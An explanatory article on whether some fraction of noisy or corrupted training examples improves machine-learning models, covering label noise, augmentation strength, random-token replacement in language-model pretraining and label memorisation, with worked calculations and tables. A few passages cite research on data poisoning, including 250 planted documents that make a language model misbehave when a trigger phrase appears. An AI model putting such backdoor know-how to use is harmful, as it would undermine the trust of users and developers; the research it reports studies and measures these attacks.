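# Is there an optimal fraction of noisy or corrupted examples in training data?

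## What the question means

Machine-learning models learn from examples, such as labelled photographs, questions paired with answers, or long stretches of ordinary text. Large collections of examples contain errors. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey, cites reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The standard response is to clean the data. People who build image classifiers try to find and discard examples whose labels look wrong, and people who build language models filter web text, often severely. For example, the training set DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*).

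The corruption fraction is the share of training examples (or of tokens, the word-pieces into which language models divide text) that are wrong, damaged or unwanted. In some controlled experiments, models did better when this fraction was above zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that adding toxic forum posts to a language model's training text could make the model less toxic, provided that they then adjusted its internal workings to suppress toxicity. If results like this hold up, the best corruption fraction for some purposes is above zero. Whether a given experiment supports such a claim depends a good deal on how the experimenters corrupted the data and what comparisons they made.

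### Training, stages and seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training begins from random values. At each step a program takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how far the network's outputs lie from the targets) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

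Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. An epoch is a full pass through the dataset, and training may run for many. The formula does not distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones, so both affect the parameters in the same way. A large network can fit the accidents of its training sample, including the errors, and so do worse on new cases. Regularisation is anything in training that stops this. Several explanations of why noise might help amount to the claim that it acts as regularisation.

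Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is called the base model. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the steps that turn the model into a helpful and harmless assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

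Training also involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random starting parameters, the order of the examples, and often which examples the experimenters corrupt. Two runs that differ only in seed give somewhat different models, so a gain of half a point at 5% corruption may be due to chance if two clean runs differ by a whole point. How often researchers repeat a run depends largely on how much computation it takes. Li and colleagues, whose runs each took up to twelve hours on sixteen high-end processors, trained every configuration twice. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, worked with small networks and could average over a hundred runs.

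### Kinds of corruption

Label noise is a wrong target attached to an intact input, such as a clear photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Song and colleagues distinguish several forms of it. With symmetric noise at rate τ and c classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and turns into each of the other labels with probability τ/(c − 1). With asymmetric noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others, since people mistake a dog for a cat more readily than for a fish. With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the individual picture, so a dog half hidden behind a sofa is more likely to be mislabelled than one in plain view. This last form is probably the closest of these to real human error, and also the hardest to model.

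Input noise corrupts the input but leaves the label correct, as in a blurred or speckled photograph of a dog that is still labelled "dog". Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this attribute noise and trace it to causes such as faulty sensors and missing measurements.

Mismatched pairs occur in datasets of images and captions, which are usually taken from the web. In a mismatched pair, the image and the caption are each fine on their own but don't belong together, such as a picture of a beach with a caption describing a kitchen.

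Low-quality text includes keyword lists and fragments of menus from web pages. For their experiments, Mohri and colleagues made two extreme versions, one by putting the words of real documents in random order and the other by filling documents with invented "words" of three to eight random letters. Harmful text may be perfectly fluent, such as an abusive forum post or a confident answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. It counts as corruption only because the developer does not want the model to write like that.

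For language models, the distinction between labels and inputs is less clear, since each token is the target for the tokens before it, but a version of it still applies. Mohri and colleagues contrast strange-looking text, which a large enough model might learn to treat separately, with ordinary-looking text that contains a false continuation, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They expect the false continuations to cause the serious harm, because they act like wrong labels. An arithmetic error in a worked solution is also a false continuation.

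### Fraction, count and strength

"Ten per cent noise" can refer to the corruption fraction, which is the share of examples altered, or to the corruption strength, which is how badly each affected example is altered. Suppose a dataset contains 45,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and the noise is salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. An experimenter who adds noise to 4,500 photographs and leaves the rest alone might report a figure of 10%, and so might one who adds noise to all 45,000, altering about 102 of the 1,024 pixels in each.

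Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the fraction of noisy images and the strength of the noise separately, testing nine fractions from 0% to 100% and three strengths for each type of noise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted every training image and varied only the strength, which they set as the probability that any given pixel was replaced by a random value. The best level found with one of these designs cannot be applied to the other. Strength is harder to define for wrong labels, although labeling a wolf as a dog is plainly a milder error than labeling a teapot as a dog.

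The same fraction of bad examples means a different number of them in datasets of different sizes. One per cent is ten examples in a dataset of a thousand and ten million in a dataset of a billion. Souly and colleagues planted the same 250 poisoned documents (documents written to make a model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears) in training sets of very different sizes. The documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If an effect depends on the number of bad examples rather than the fraction, a safe fraction measured on a small dataset can't be applied to a large one.

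### Fixed and resampled noise

An error can sit in the dataset for good, or it can be drawn afresh every time training uses the example. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) contains a clear case of fixed noise: its authors took a dataset of images in 100 classes, gave a random 20% of the training images a class drawn at random, and saved the result as the new training set. (A random draw sometimes hits the true class, so the expected share of wrong labels was really 19.8%. With ten classes the same recipe would yield 18%.)

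Resampled noise appears mostly in theory and in data augmentation, the practice of altering training images by cropping, rotating or adding noise. *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) defines it as replacing the true label with a fresh noisy one each time training accesses the sample. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analysed the equivalent for numerical targets, adding an independently chosen random amount, zero on average, to each target at every step. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, call augmentation static if it alters the training set once and dynamic if it alters an image anew each time the image is used.

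Suppose training makes 100 passes over photographs in ten classes, with 20% symmetric label noise. If the noise is fixed, a dog photograph mislabelled "cat" keeps that label in all 100 passes, and nothing about that example points to the truth. If the noise is resampled on each pass, every photograph carries its true label in about 80 passes and any particular wrong label in about two. The labels on each photograph then still favour the right answer, although they vary randomly between passes. A beneficial level of resampled noise is therefore weak evidence of how many permanent errors a dataset can bear. If training makes a single pass, the distinction disappears because no example is repeated.

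### The shape of the curve

Toxicologists plot an organism's response against the dose of a substance. The same kind of plot, usually called a dose-response curve, can show how some measure of a model changes with the fraction or strength of corruption in its training data. The curve can take several shapes.

If performance declines steadily as corruption increases, cleaning the data is worthwhile for as long as the improvement justifies the expense. If performance stays flat up to some level of corruption and then declines, cleaning below that level wastes money, though adding errors has no benefit either. The useful figure in that case is a tolerance, the highest level of corruption that does no measurable harm, rather than an optimum.

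When people speak of an optimal fraction of noise, they have in mind an inverted U, where the score rises as corruption increases from zero, peaks and then falls. (Where lower scores are better, as with toxicity, the curve is an upright U.) Either curve has an interior optimum, which is a best level above zero and below the highest level tested. Biologists call this pattern hormesis, a benefit from small doses of something harmful in large ones. A practitioner who trusts such a curve might stop cleaning the data early, or even add corruption on purpose, but the optimum could well be different with another model or dataset.

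When the curve is still rising at the highest level tested, the experiment has shown that more noisy or corrupted examples are better up to that level, but it has not located an optimum. The sensible next step is to test higher levels.

Threshold curves stay nearly flat, change abruptly at some level of corruption, and then flatten again. A safety margin is necessary because good results below the threshold don't show where it is. If the threshold depends on the number of bad examples rather than their fraction, a dataset can cross it just by growing. At a contamination rate of 0.01%, a dataset of 100,000 examples contains ten bad ones, and a dataset of ten million contains a thousand.

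Experimenters see these curves only at the noise levels they choose to test. If the true peak lies at 5% and they test 0%, 25% and 50%, they may well report a steady decline. Chance can also raise a middle point and produce an apparent peak, so claims about a curve's shape need statistical tests as well as a plot.

### Best by what measure, at what stage, compared with what

A fraction of corrupted examples can be optimal only with respect to a particular measure. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues scored each of their classifiers twice, on clean test images and on fully corrupted ones. The clean score is more relevant to a camera in a photographic studio than to one in a dusty factory, and there is no reason to expect one corruption fraction to maximise both scores. Developers of language models face the same problem because they care about both toxicity and general knowledge. When two measures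 have different best fractions, someone has to decide how much performance on one measure to give up for the other.

The answer depends on whether corruption enters in pretraining or post-training, and on whether researchers measure its effects before or after post-training. Li and colleagues put toxic text into pretraining and measured toxicity both in the base model and after several later interventions. Only the first measurement matters to someone who will use the base model as it is, but most people use models that have been through post-training.

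Experiments also differ in what they hold constant. In a replacing design, the dataset stays the same size, and each bad example takes the place of a clean one. Kaplan (2026) used this design in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, varying the share of subtly harmful medical advice in a fine-tuning set from none to all. In an adding design, the amount of clean data stays the same and bad data is added to it, as in the toxic-text experiment of Li and colleagues. If C is the number of clean examples and B the number of bad ones, the corruption fraction is B/(C + B) in both designs, but C shrinks as B grows only in the replacing design.

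An invented example shows how much the answer can depend on this. A company has 10,000 clean examples, and its classifier reaches 80% accuracy. Every 1,000 clean examples removed lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The first 2,000 bad examples raise accuracy by half a point per thousand, perhaps through some regularising effect, and each further thousand lowers it by half a point.

| Bad examples | Replacing: fraction | Replacing: accuracy | Adding: fraction | Adding: accuracy |
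|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 79.5% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 79.0% | 16.7% | 81.0% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 77.5% | 23.1% | 80.5% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 76.0% | 28.6% | 80.0% |

Although the bad examples have exactly the same effect in both designs, replacing clean examples with them gives a steady decline and a best fraction of zero, while adding them to the clean examples gives an inverted U that peaks at 16.7%. Both results are correct. Replacing tests whether a bad example is worth more than a clean one, which matters to a company that can train on only a limited amount of data. Adding tests whether a bad example is worth more than nothing, which matters to someone who has already collected the bad examples and must decide whether to discard them.

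Adding examples to a dataset usually means more training steps, so a gain may come from the extra training. Experimenters can check this by training on the original data for the same number of steps. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Homeopathic Learning*, where they added clean examples to poisoned ones. They kept 5,000 poisoned examples and added up to 100,000 clean ones, which lowered the poisoned fraction from 100% to under 5%. For comparison, they trained another model on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required. They also ran a replacing design, in which they kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned fraction.

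## Corrupted inputs and the strength of data augmentation

Researchers have trained neural networks on deliberately noisy inputs since the early 1990s, and this is probably the best-understood way that corruption can improve a model. They usually resample the noise during training. For a model as simple as a straight line, one can calculate the best noise strength by hand.

### A straight line with noisy inputs

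Suppose that an outcome y depends on a single input x through y = βx + e, where β is the true slope and e is a random residual with variance σ². The input has mean zero and variance one, and there are n training examples. Ordinary least squares picks the slope b that gives the smallest average squared error on those examples. Now suppose that training adds a fresh random amount d to x every time it uses an example, and that d has mean zero and variance s². Averaged over the noise, the loss on one example is

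E[(y − b(x + d))²] = (y − bx)² + s²b²

The cross term drops out because d is zero on average. Training on noisy inputs therefore has the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty of s² times the squared slope, which is called ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes this equivalence as a well-known result that is exact for linear regression. Bishop's *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) extended it to neural networks with small amounts of noise. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) explains that Tikhonov regularisation adds a term to the loss that encodes some notion of smoothness, which keeps the network's output from changing sharply when the input changes a little.

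The penalty pulls the slope towards zero. If the training inputs have a sample variance of exactly one, the new slope is the least-squares slope divided by 1 + s², and its expected squared error is

(σ²/n + s⁴β²) / (1 + s²)²

The term σ²/n is the chance variation of the least-squares slope, which shrinking reduces. The term s⁴β² comes from the bias that shrinking introduces. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best noise variance:

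s² = σ²/(nβ²)

If β = 1 and σ² = 4, the best noise variance with 20 examples is 0.2, which reduces the squared error from 0.200 to 0.167. With 2,000 examples, the best noise variance is 0.002, which reduces the squared error by only about 0.2%.

| Noise variance s² | Squared error, 20 examples | Squared error, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.0292 |
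| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.1120 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.2505 |

For any finite n, the best noise variance is above zero, so an interior optimum provably exists. In practice, it matters only when data is scarce relative to the residual variance. Keeping the best noise variance for 20 examples when training on 2,000 would multiply the error by almost fifteen. The formula also depends on β and σ², which nobody knows before fitting the model.

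The benefit depends heavily on the noise being fresh. If the experimenter adds noise once and saves the result, the slope shrinks by roughly the same factor, but the errors in the saved inputs also add chance variation. In the case with 20 examples, an approximate calculation gives the best fixed noise as near s² = 0.09, which reduces the squared error by about 3% at most, compared with 17% for fresh noise. If σ² were smaller than β², fixed noise of any strength would increase the error.

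### When the test inputs are noisy too

Noise in training can also help for a reason unrelated to small samples. Suppose that the model will meet inputs that carry noise of variance t², perhaps from a cheap sensor. A model with slope b then has an expected squared error of

σ² + (β − b)² + t²b²

which is smallest when b = β/(1 + t²). With unlimited data, training with noise of variance s² produces the slope β/(1 + s²). The best training noise is therefore t², exactly the noise in the test inputs. With β = 1 and t² = 0.5, a model trained on clean inputs has an error of 0.500 above the unavoidable σ², while a model trained on matching noise has 0.333. The matched model pays for this on clean inputs, where its error is 0.111 above σ² and the cleanly trained model's is zero.

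When data is limited and the test inputs are noisy, the two effects combine:

1 + s² = (1 + t²)(1 + σ²/(nβ²))

In the example with 20 training examples and t² = 0.5, this gives a best s² of 0.8. As n grows, the second factor approaches one and only the matching effect remains. An engineer who finds that noise helps should ask which effect is responsible, since more data will remove the small-sample benefit but not the benefit from matching.

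### Small networks on heavily corrupted images

Tahmassebpur and colleagues studied much the same questions using networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. They used three collections of small greyscale images, each in ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). In the main experiment, the noise stayed fixed throughout training and the test images were clean. The noise strength, p, is the probability that a random shade replaces a given pixel. The accuracy figures are averages over 100 runs at each value of p.

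Accuracy fell slowly as p rose. At p = 0.75, where a person can hardly recognise the training images, the networks still classified 80–90% of clean digits and 70–80% of clean clothing and character images correctly. At p = 0.8, accuracy was about 70% or higher on all three datasets, and it stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing until p was close to 1. This is evidence that the networks tolerate noise in training, but it gives no reason to add noise when the test images are clean.

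In a separate experiment on the digits, they also corrupted the test images and varied the two levels independently. They used resampled noise and trained 20 networks at each of 21 training levels. For any given level of test corruption, accuracy rose and then fell as training corruption increased, peaking where the training level was close to the test level. So the best training corruption for clean test images was near zero. With 60,000 training images and simple pictures, this experiment is close to the unlimited-data case of the straight line, so one would expect matching the two levels to matter most.

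Someone who doesn't know how noisy the test images will be needs a compromise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues averaged accuracy over all test noise levels from 0 to 1 and found the highest average at a training level of about 0.65. This average treats every test level as equally likely, so the best training level would be lower for a camera that usually produces only mildly noisy pictures.

They also worked out why networks can still learn from such heavily corrupted images. According to their theory, which applies to very wide networks at high noise, the trained network assigns a new image to the class whose template overlaps with it most. A class's template is the pixel-by-pixel average of its clean training images minus the average of the whole training set. Roughly, the reason is that training images at p = 1 are pure noise and interchangeable, but when a little of the original picture remains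 in each, the random parts largely cancel across thousands of images while the class's common features add up.

The strength of the surviving signal relative to the noise grows in proportion to

(1 − p)² × (number of pixels) × (training images per class)

Going from p = 0.8 to p = 0.9 halves the share of surviving pixels, so by this formula it takes four times as many images to make up the loss. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the numbers of images and pixels at p = 0.97, the measured signal closely followed the formula. Below about p = 0.9, their networks began to deviate from it. The formula also works only if the class averages differ in a way that helps distinguish the classes. The average handwritten 3 still looks like a 3, but the average of a thousand photographs of dogs in every pose is a brown blur that looks much like the average of a thousand cats.

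### How strong should augmentation be?

Pixels replaced with random shades carry no information about the world. Most data augmentation is different, because a slightly rotated or darkened photograph of a dog is still a plausible photograph of a dog, and training on it helps teach the network that angle and lighting don't change the label. The strength of the augmentation still matters, because an image distorted far enough is useless for training.

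*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) uses a single number, M, to set the strength of all its transformations. It applies a set number of them to each training image, chosen at random from a list of 14 that includes rotation, shearing, shifting and changes of colour and contrast. Sharing one strength setting lost little accuracy in the paper's tests, where changing the strength of rotation alone improved accuracy by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

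Cubuk and colleagues then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, across a range of distortion strengths (M), averaging over 20 random initialisations. Accuracy rose and then fell as M increased, and the best M depended on the size of the network and of the training set. Larger networks did best with stronger distortion, which fits the idea of augmentation as regularisation. Larger training sets also did best with stronger distortion, although they gained only about 1.5 points from it, compared with up to 3.0 for small training sets.

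The result for training-set size is the opposite of the straight-line result, where the best noise shrinks as 1/n. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that aggressive distortion leaves too little signal in a small dataset. But their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, do not fit the trend. With the core set of 73,000 images, the best M was 9 for both networks they tried. With about 531,000 images added, it was 5 for the smaller network and 7 for the larger. The added images were easier and other training settings also changed, so this doesn't refute the trend, but it suggests that the number of examples is not the only thing that matters.

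On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best augmentation strength M was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for the more accurate EfficientNet-B5. The two networks also differed in image size and length of training, so the difference in M can't be attributed entirely to model size. Augmentation still helped less at the wrong strength. A set of augmentations that an earlier automated search had chosen using a small network and a fraction of the data raised EfficientNet-B5's accuracy from 83.2% to 83.3%, while RandAugment, tuned on the full task, reached 83.9%.

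### Robustness to damaged photographs

A network trained only on clean photographs performs poorly on images with fog, blur or sensor noise. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started with a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise (bell-curve noise, added independently to each pixel). They kept half of every batch clean and varied only the noise's standard deviation, so their results show the effect of corruption strength when 50% of the examples are corrupted.

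As the training noise increased, accuracy on the damaged photographs rose and then fell. It peaked at 49.4%, against 39.2% without noise, when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Some of this gain was to be expected, because ImageNet-C itself includes Gaussian noise. But accuracy also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%, on damage that involves no noise, such as blur and weather. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

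The straight-line theory explains only part of this. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.38, so the best training noise was stronger than any in the test. One possible reason is that half the training images were clean, and the network had to handle every noise level from clean to very noisy.

Clean accuracy can fall further when every training image is noisy. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained networks with many strengths of noise applied over the whole image. Stronger noise made the networks more robust to noise but less accurate on clean images. At their chosen setting on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.1%. Errors on corrupted images fell by 11% relative to the baseline, but hardly at all when they excluded corruptions that were themselves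 noise.

Their remedy was to add noise only inside a randomly placed square. On CIFAR-10 this raised clean accuracy slightly, to 96.6%, and cut errors on damaged images by 20%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it cut errors on damaged images by 13% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%, and only a larger network avoided the loss. Clean accuracy and robustness peaked at different noise strengths, so Lopes and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most robust network above a minimum clean accuracy. Their choice therefore depended on the minimum they set.

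Training that makes a network robust to one kind of corruption can also make it less robust to another. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training with Gaussian noise significantly lowered accuracy on images with severe fog or reduced contrast. An average over 15 kinds of corruption hides such losses, which matters if the network is meant for a car that will drive in fog.

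### Classes that lose while the average gains

Averages over classes can be misleading in the same way. ImageNet networks usually train on random crops, which are parts of a photograph cut out and enlarged. The standard setting allows crops as small as 8% of the picture's area, which was also the strongest cropping that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tried in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024). Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that strong cropping helped average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes by as much as 20 percentage points. They found similar class-dependent effects for random colour changes, and *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended the question to methods that blend two images into one.

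Kirichenko and colleagues re-examined the losses and found that faulty test labels accounted for many of them. For example, accuracy on photographs labelled "barn spider" dropped from 63% with mild cropping to 47% with the strongest. But many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, and when Kirichenko and colleagues counted as correct any label that human reviewers had accepted, the strongest cropping was the best setting for barn spiders. Strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than four points in 83 classes with the original labels, but in 37 with the reviewed labels, and none of those lost more than 11 points.

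The remaining losses came from tight crops that kept their original labels. A crop of a car, for example, may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". A network trained on enough of these crops learns to classify photographs of wheels as "car", so its accuracy on wheels falls. Augmentation that is too strong therefore turns input noise into label noise, and it lowers accuracy on a class other than the one whose pictures were cropped.

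This explains why the other classes still got worse when Balestriero and colleagues applied the augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as cars, and accuracy on the affected group of classes rose by 2.5%. The best strength for a dataset is therefore a compromise between classes, and a developer who cares about a particular class should measure accuracy on that class separately.

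### Random tokens in repeated text

Language-model developers have recently started adding noise to inputs because they are running short of good text. They can train for many epochs on the same documents, but eventually the model memorises them and its predictions on new text get worse. One remedy is to replace a share of the input tokens with random ones, redrawn at each step, while still training the model to predict the true next token.

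Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, generally for 100 epochs or more. Without noise, the loss on unseen text reached its lowest point, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose. The lowest loss was 3.912 with 5% of input tokens replaced, 3.841 with 15%, and 3.865 with 30%. With 15%, the best rate tested, the model kept improving until epoch 28.

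The best rate of random tokens changed when Chen and colleagues combined them with two other augmentations, which had the model predict some sequences backwards and sometimes predict a token several places ahead instead of the next one. With both added, 5% random tokens gave a loss of 3.805, and 15% gave 3.879. They attribute this to interference, since predicting further ahead depends on an intact local context. When several regularisers are used together, the best amount of each is likely to be smaller than when it is used alone.

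The best rate also depends on when training stops. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained a 336-million-parameter model on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text for about 22 epochs. They compared noisy and clean runs at each run's lowest loss and at the end of training. The table gives the average improvement over clean training in nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.

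| Input tokens replaced | Improvement in lowest loss | Improvement in final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.061 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.78 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 1.09 |
| 30% | 0.022 | 1.36 |
| 50% | −0.102 | 1.85 |

At the lowest loss, the curve is an inverted U that peaks at 10%. The evidence for the peak's exact position is weak. The 10% rate beat both 5% and 20% in all three seeds, but in one seed it beat 5% by only 0.001. At the end of training, the curve is still rising at 50%, the highest rate tested.

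The numbers in the last column are large mainly because the clean runs trained for too long. Their loss fell to a minimum of about 4.9, then rose to about 7.4 by the end of training. Even with 50% random tokens, the final loss was about 5.5. Heavy noise limited the damage from overlong training, but stopping the clean run at its minimum would have given a better model. The small improvements in the middle column are the relevant ones for a developer who can monitor the loss and stop training.

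Shin and Kim's explanation closely resembles the straight-line case. They analysed artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it. A model that sees a token which may be a random substitute does best to hedge. Its ideal prediction is

α × (the true prediction for that token) + (1 − α) × (the overall frequencies of tokens in the text)

where α is the probability that the token it sees is genuine. Random tokens thus pull predictions towards the overall average, much as noisy inputs pull the slope towards zero. The pull makes the model less sensitive to accidents of the sample, at the price of a bias.

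This predicts that corruption will only do harm when data is plentiful or when training repeats it too few times for harmful memorisation, and the experiments confirmed both. On 140 million tokens of the artificial text, where the model hardly repeated any data, replacing 15% of tokens raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. When Shin and Kim trained on the web text for two epochs, random tokens raised the lowest loss by 0.06. With an eight-epoch schedule, random tokens lowered it by 0.17 on Korean text and 0.10 on Japanese.

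Corrupted inputs should also do more harm in very predictable text, because the correct prediction is far from the average. Random tokens did harm at every rate tested in a collection of census records written in a rigid format. This was the only one of ten collections where the final loss got worse, although the effect on two collections of database code was too small to distinguish from chance.

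How long noise delays memorisation probably depends on the amount of text and the size of the model. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) studied models that learn by restoring masked tokens, so their normal training includes heavy, constantly changing corruption. These models also began to overfit when trained for up to 1,000 epochs, though more unique text delayed overfitting and larger model size brought it on sooner. In Shin and Kim's experiments on Korean web text, random tokens removed 53% of the late rise in loss for a model with 134 million parameters but only 35% for one with 336 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, so it would be rash to apply a noise rate of 10% or 15% to a large one.

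If noise works as a regulariser, other regularisers might work as well or better. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* by training a model of about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Hiding 10% of the input tokens did not prevent overfitting, but hiding 30% or 50% did. Drawing a new rate between 0 and 100% for each sequence raised the average score on six tests of language understanding from 46.8% to 48.0%. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reached 50.0% without corrupting the text. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units during training, reached 51.3%.

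The methods don't seem fully interchangeable, since Shin and Kim raised weight decay fivefold and found that random tokens still removed 39% to 46% of the late rise in loss. Still, comparing noisy inputs with a poorly regularised baseline is likely to overstate the noise's contribution.

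## Wrong labels in classification

In some papers, accuracy falls as the share of wrong labels rises, though often slowly. Most of these papers use fixed noise, where the errors stay the same throughout training. Other papers report that accuracy rises with resampled noise, where the errors are redrawn at random at every step, and a few prove that this must happen for certain models.

### Why networks tolerate fixed wrong labels

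With symmetric noise at rate p and K classes, the true class remains the most common label as long as its share exceeds that of each wrong class:

1 − p > p/(K − 1), or equivalently p < (K − 1)/K

If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly across the other classes, photographs of dogs have the label "dog" 50% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 5.6% of the time. A classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will still answer "dog". The correct label remains the most common until the fraction of wrong labels reaches 90% with ten classes, 50% with two and 99.9% with a thousand.

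*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for neural network classifiers whose estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones as the training set grows. Below the threshold, such a classifier eventually reaches the best possible accuracy with no special treatment of the noise. The result depends on the errors being symmetric. If every mislabeled dog is labeled "wolf", then "wolf" becomes the most common label for dogs once more than 50% of them are mislabeled, however many classes there are.

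"Eventually" can mean after a great deal of data. Suppose there are ten classes and a group of pictures so alike that a classifier can do no better than give them all their most common label. The table shows how many labels the group needs before the true label's expected lead over any particular wrong label is three times its standard deviation.

| Wrong labels | Share of true label | Share of each wrong label | Labels needed |
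|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 17 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 202 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | no number is enough |

The more labels are wrong, the more labels a classifier always needs to reach the same accuracy. With plentiful data, the loss in accuracy may be too small to notice, so accuracy can look constant up to some error rate. But this argument gives no reason to expect wrong labels to improve accuracy.

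*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that networks can tolerate wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each clean one, and accuracy on test images was still above 90%. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 10.9% of all labels were correct and each wrong digit had about 9.9%, so the mixture was just inside the threshold. They also found that training with this much noise needs a considerably larger dataset, with the increase depending on the ratio of noisy to clean examples. The experiment shows how much noise a network can tolerate when there is enough data, but it gives no reason to add noise.

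### Memorising the errors

The argument from the most common label depends on the network averaging over similar pictures. A large network can instead fit every label individually, including the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process on MNIST. They trained a network with about 670,000 parameters on 60,000 images for 200 epochs, using symmetric noise and ten seeds at each noise rate. They measured accuracy against the true labels of the test images.

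| Wrong labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy after 200 epochs | Wrong labels memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

Accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, with 40% of labels wrong, the network still gave the true class for 95.7% of the wrongly labelled training images. Memorisation began at around epoch 10 and was half complete by about epoch 20, and test accuracy fell as memorisation progressed. The final accuracies were only a little above the share of correct labels in the training set, roughly as expected if each test image took the label of a single similar training image, whether or not that label was correct.

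Both accuracy columns fall steadily as the noise rate rises. The lowest nonzero rate tested was 20%, so there could be a small peak at 1% or 2%, but nothing in the results suggests one. The best accuracies are also slightly optimistic, because the true test labels were used to choose the epoch. Training to the end or stopping when the training loss levelled off gave accuracies 12 to 66 percentage points lower.

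Baygorrea and Gomes also tried making every label wrong. Test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When more than 90% of labels are wrong, the true class is the rarest label, so the network learned to avoid the correct answer. When they instead drew every label at random from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%.

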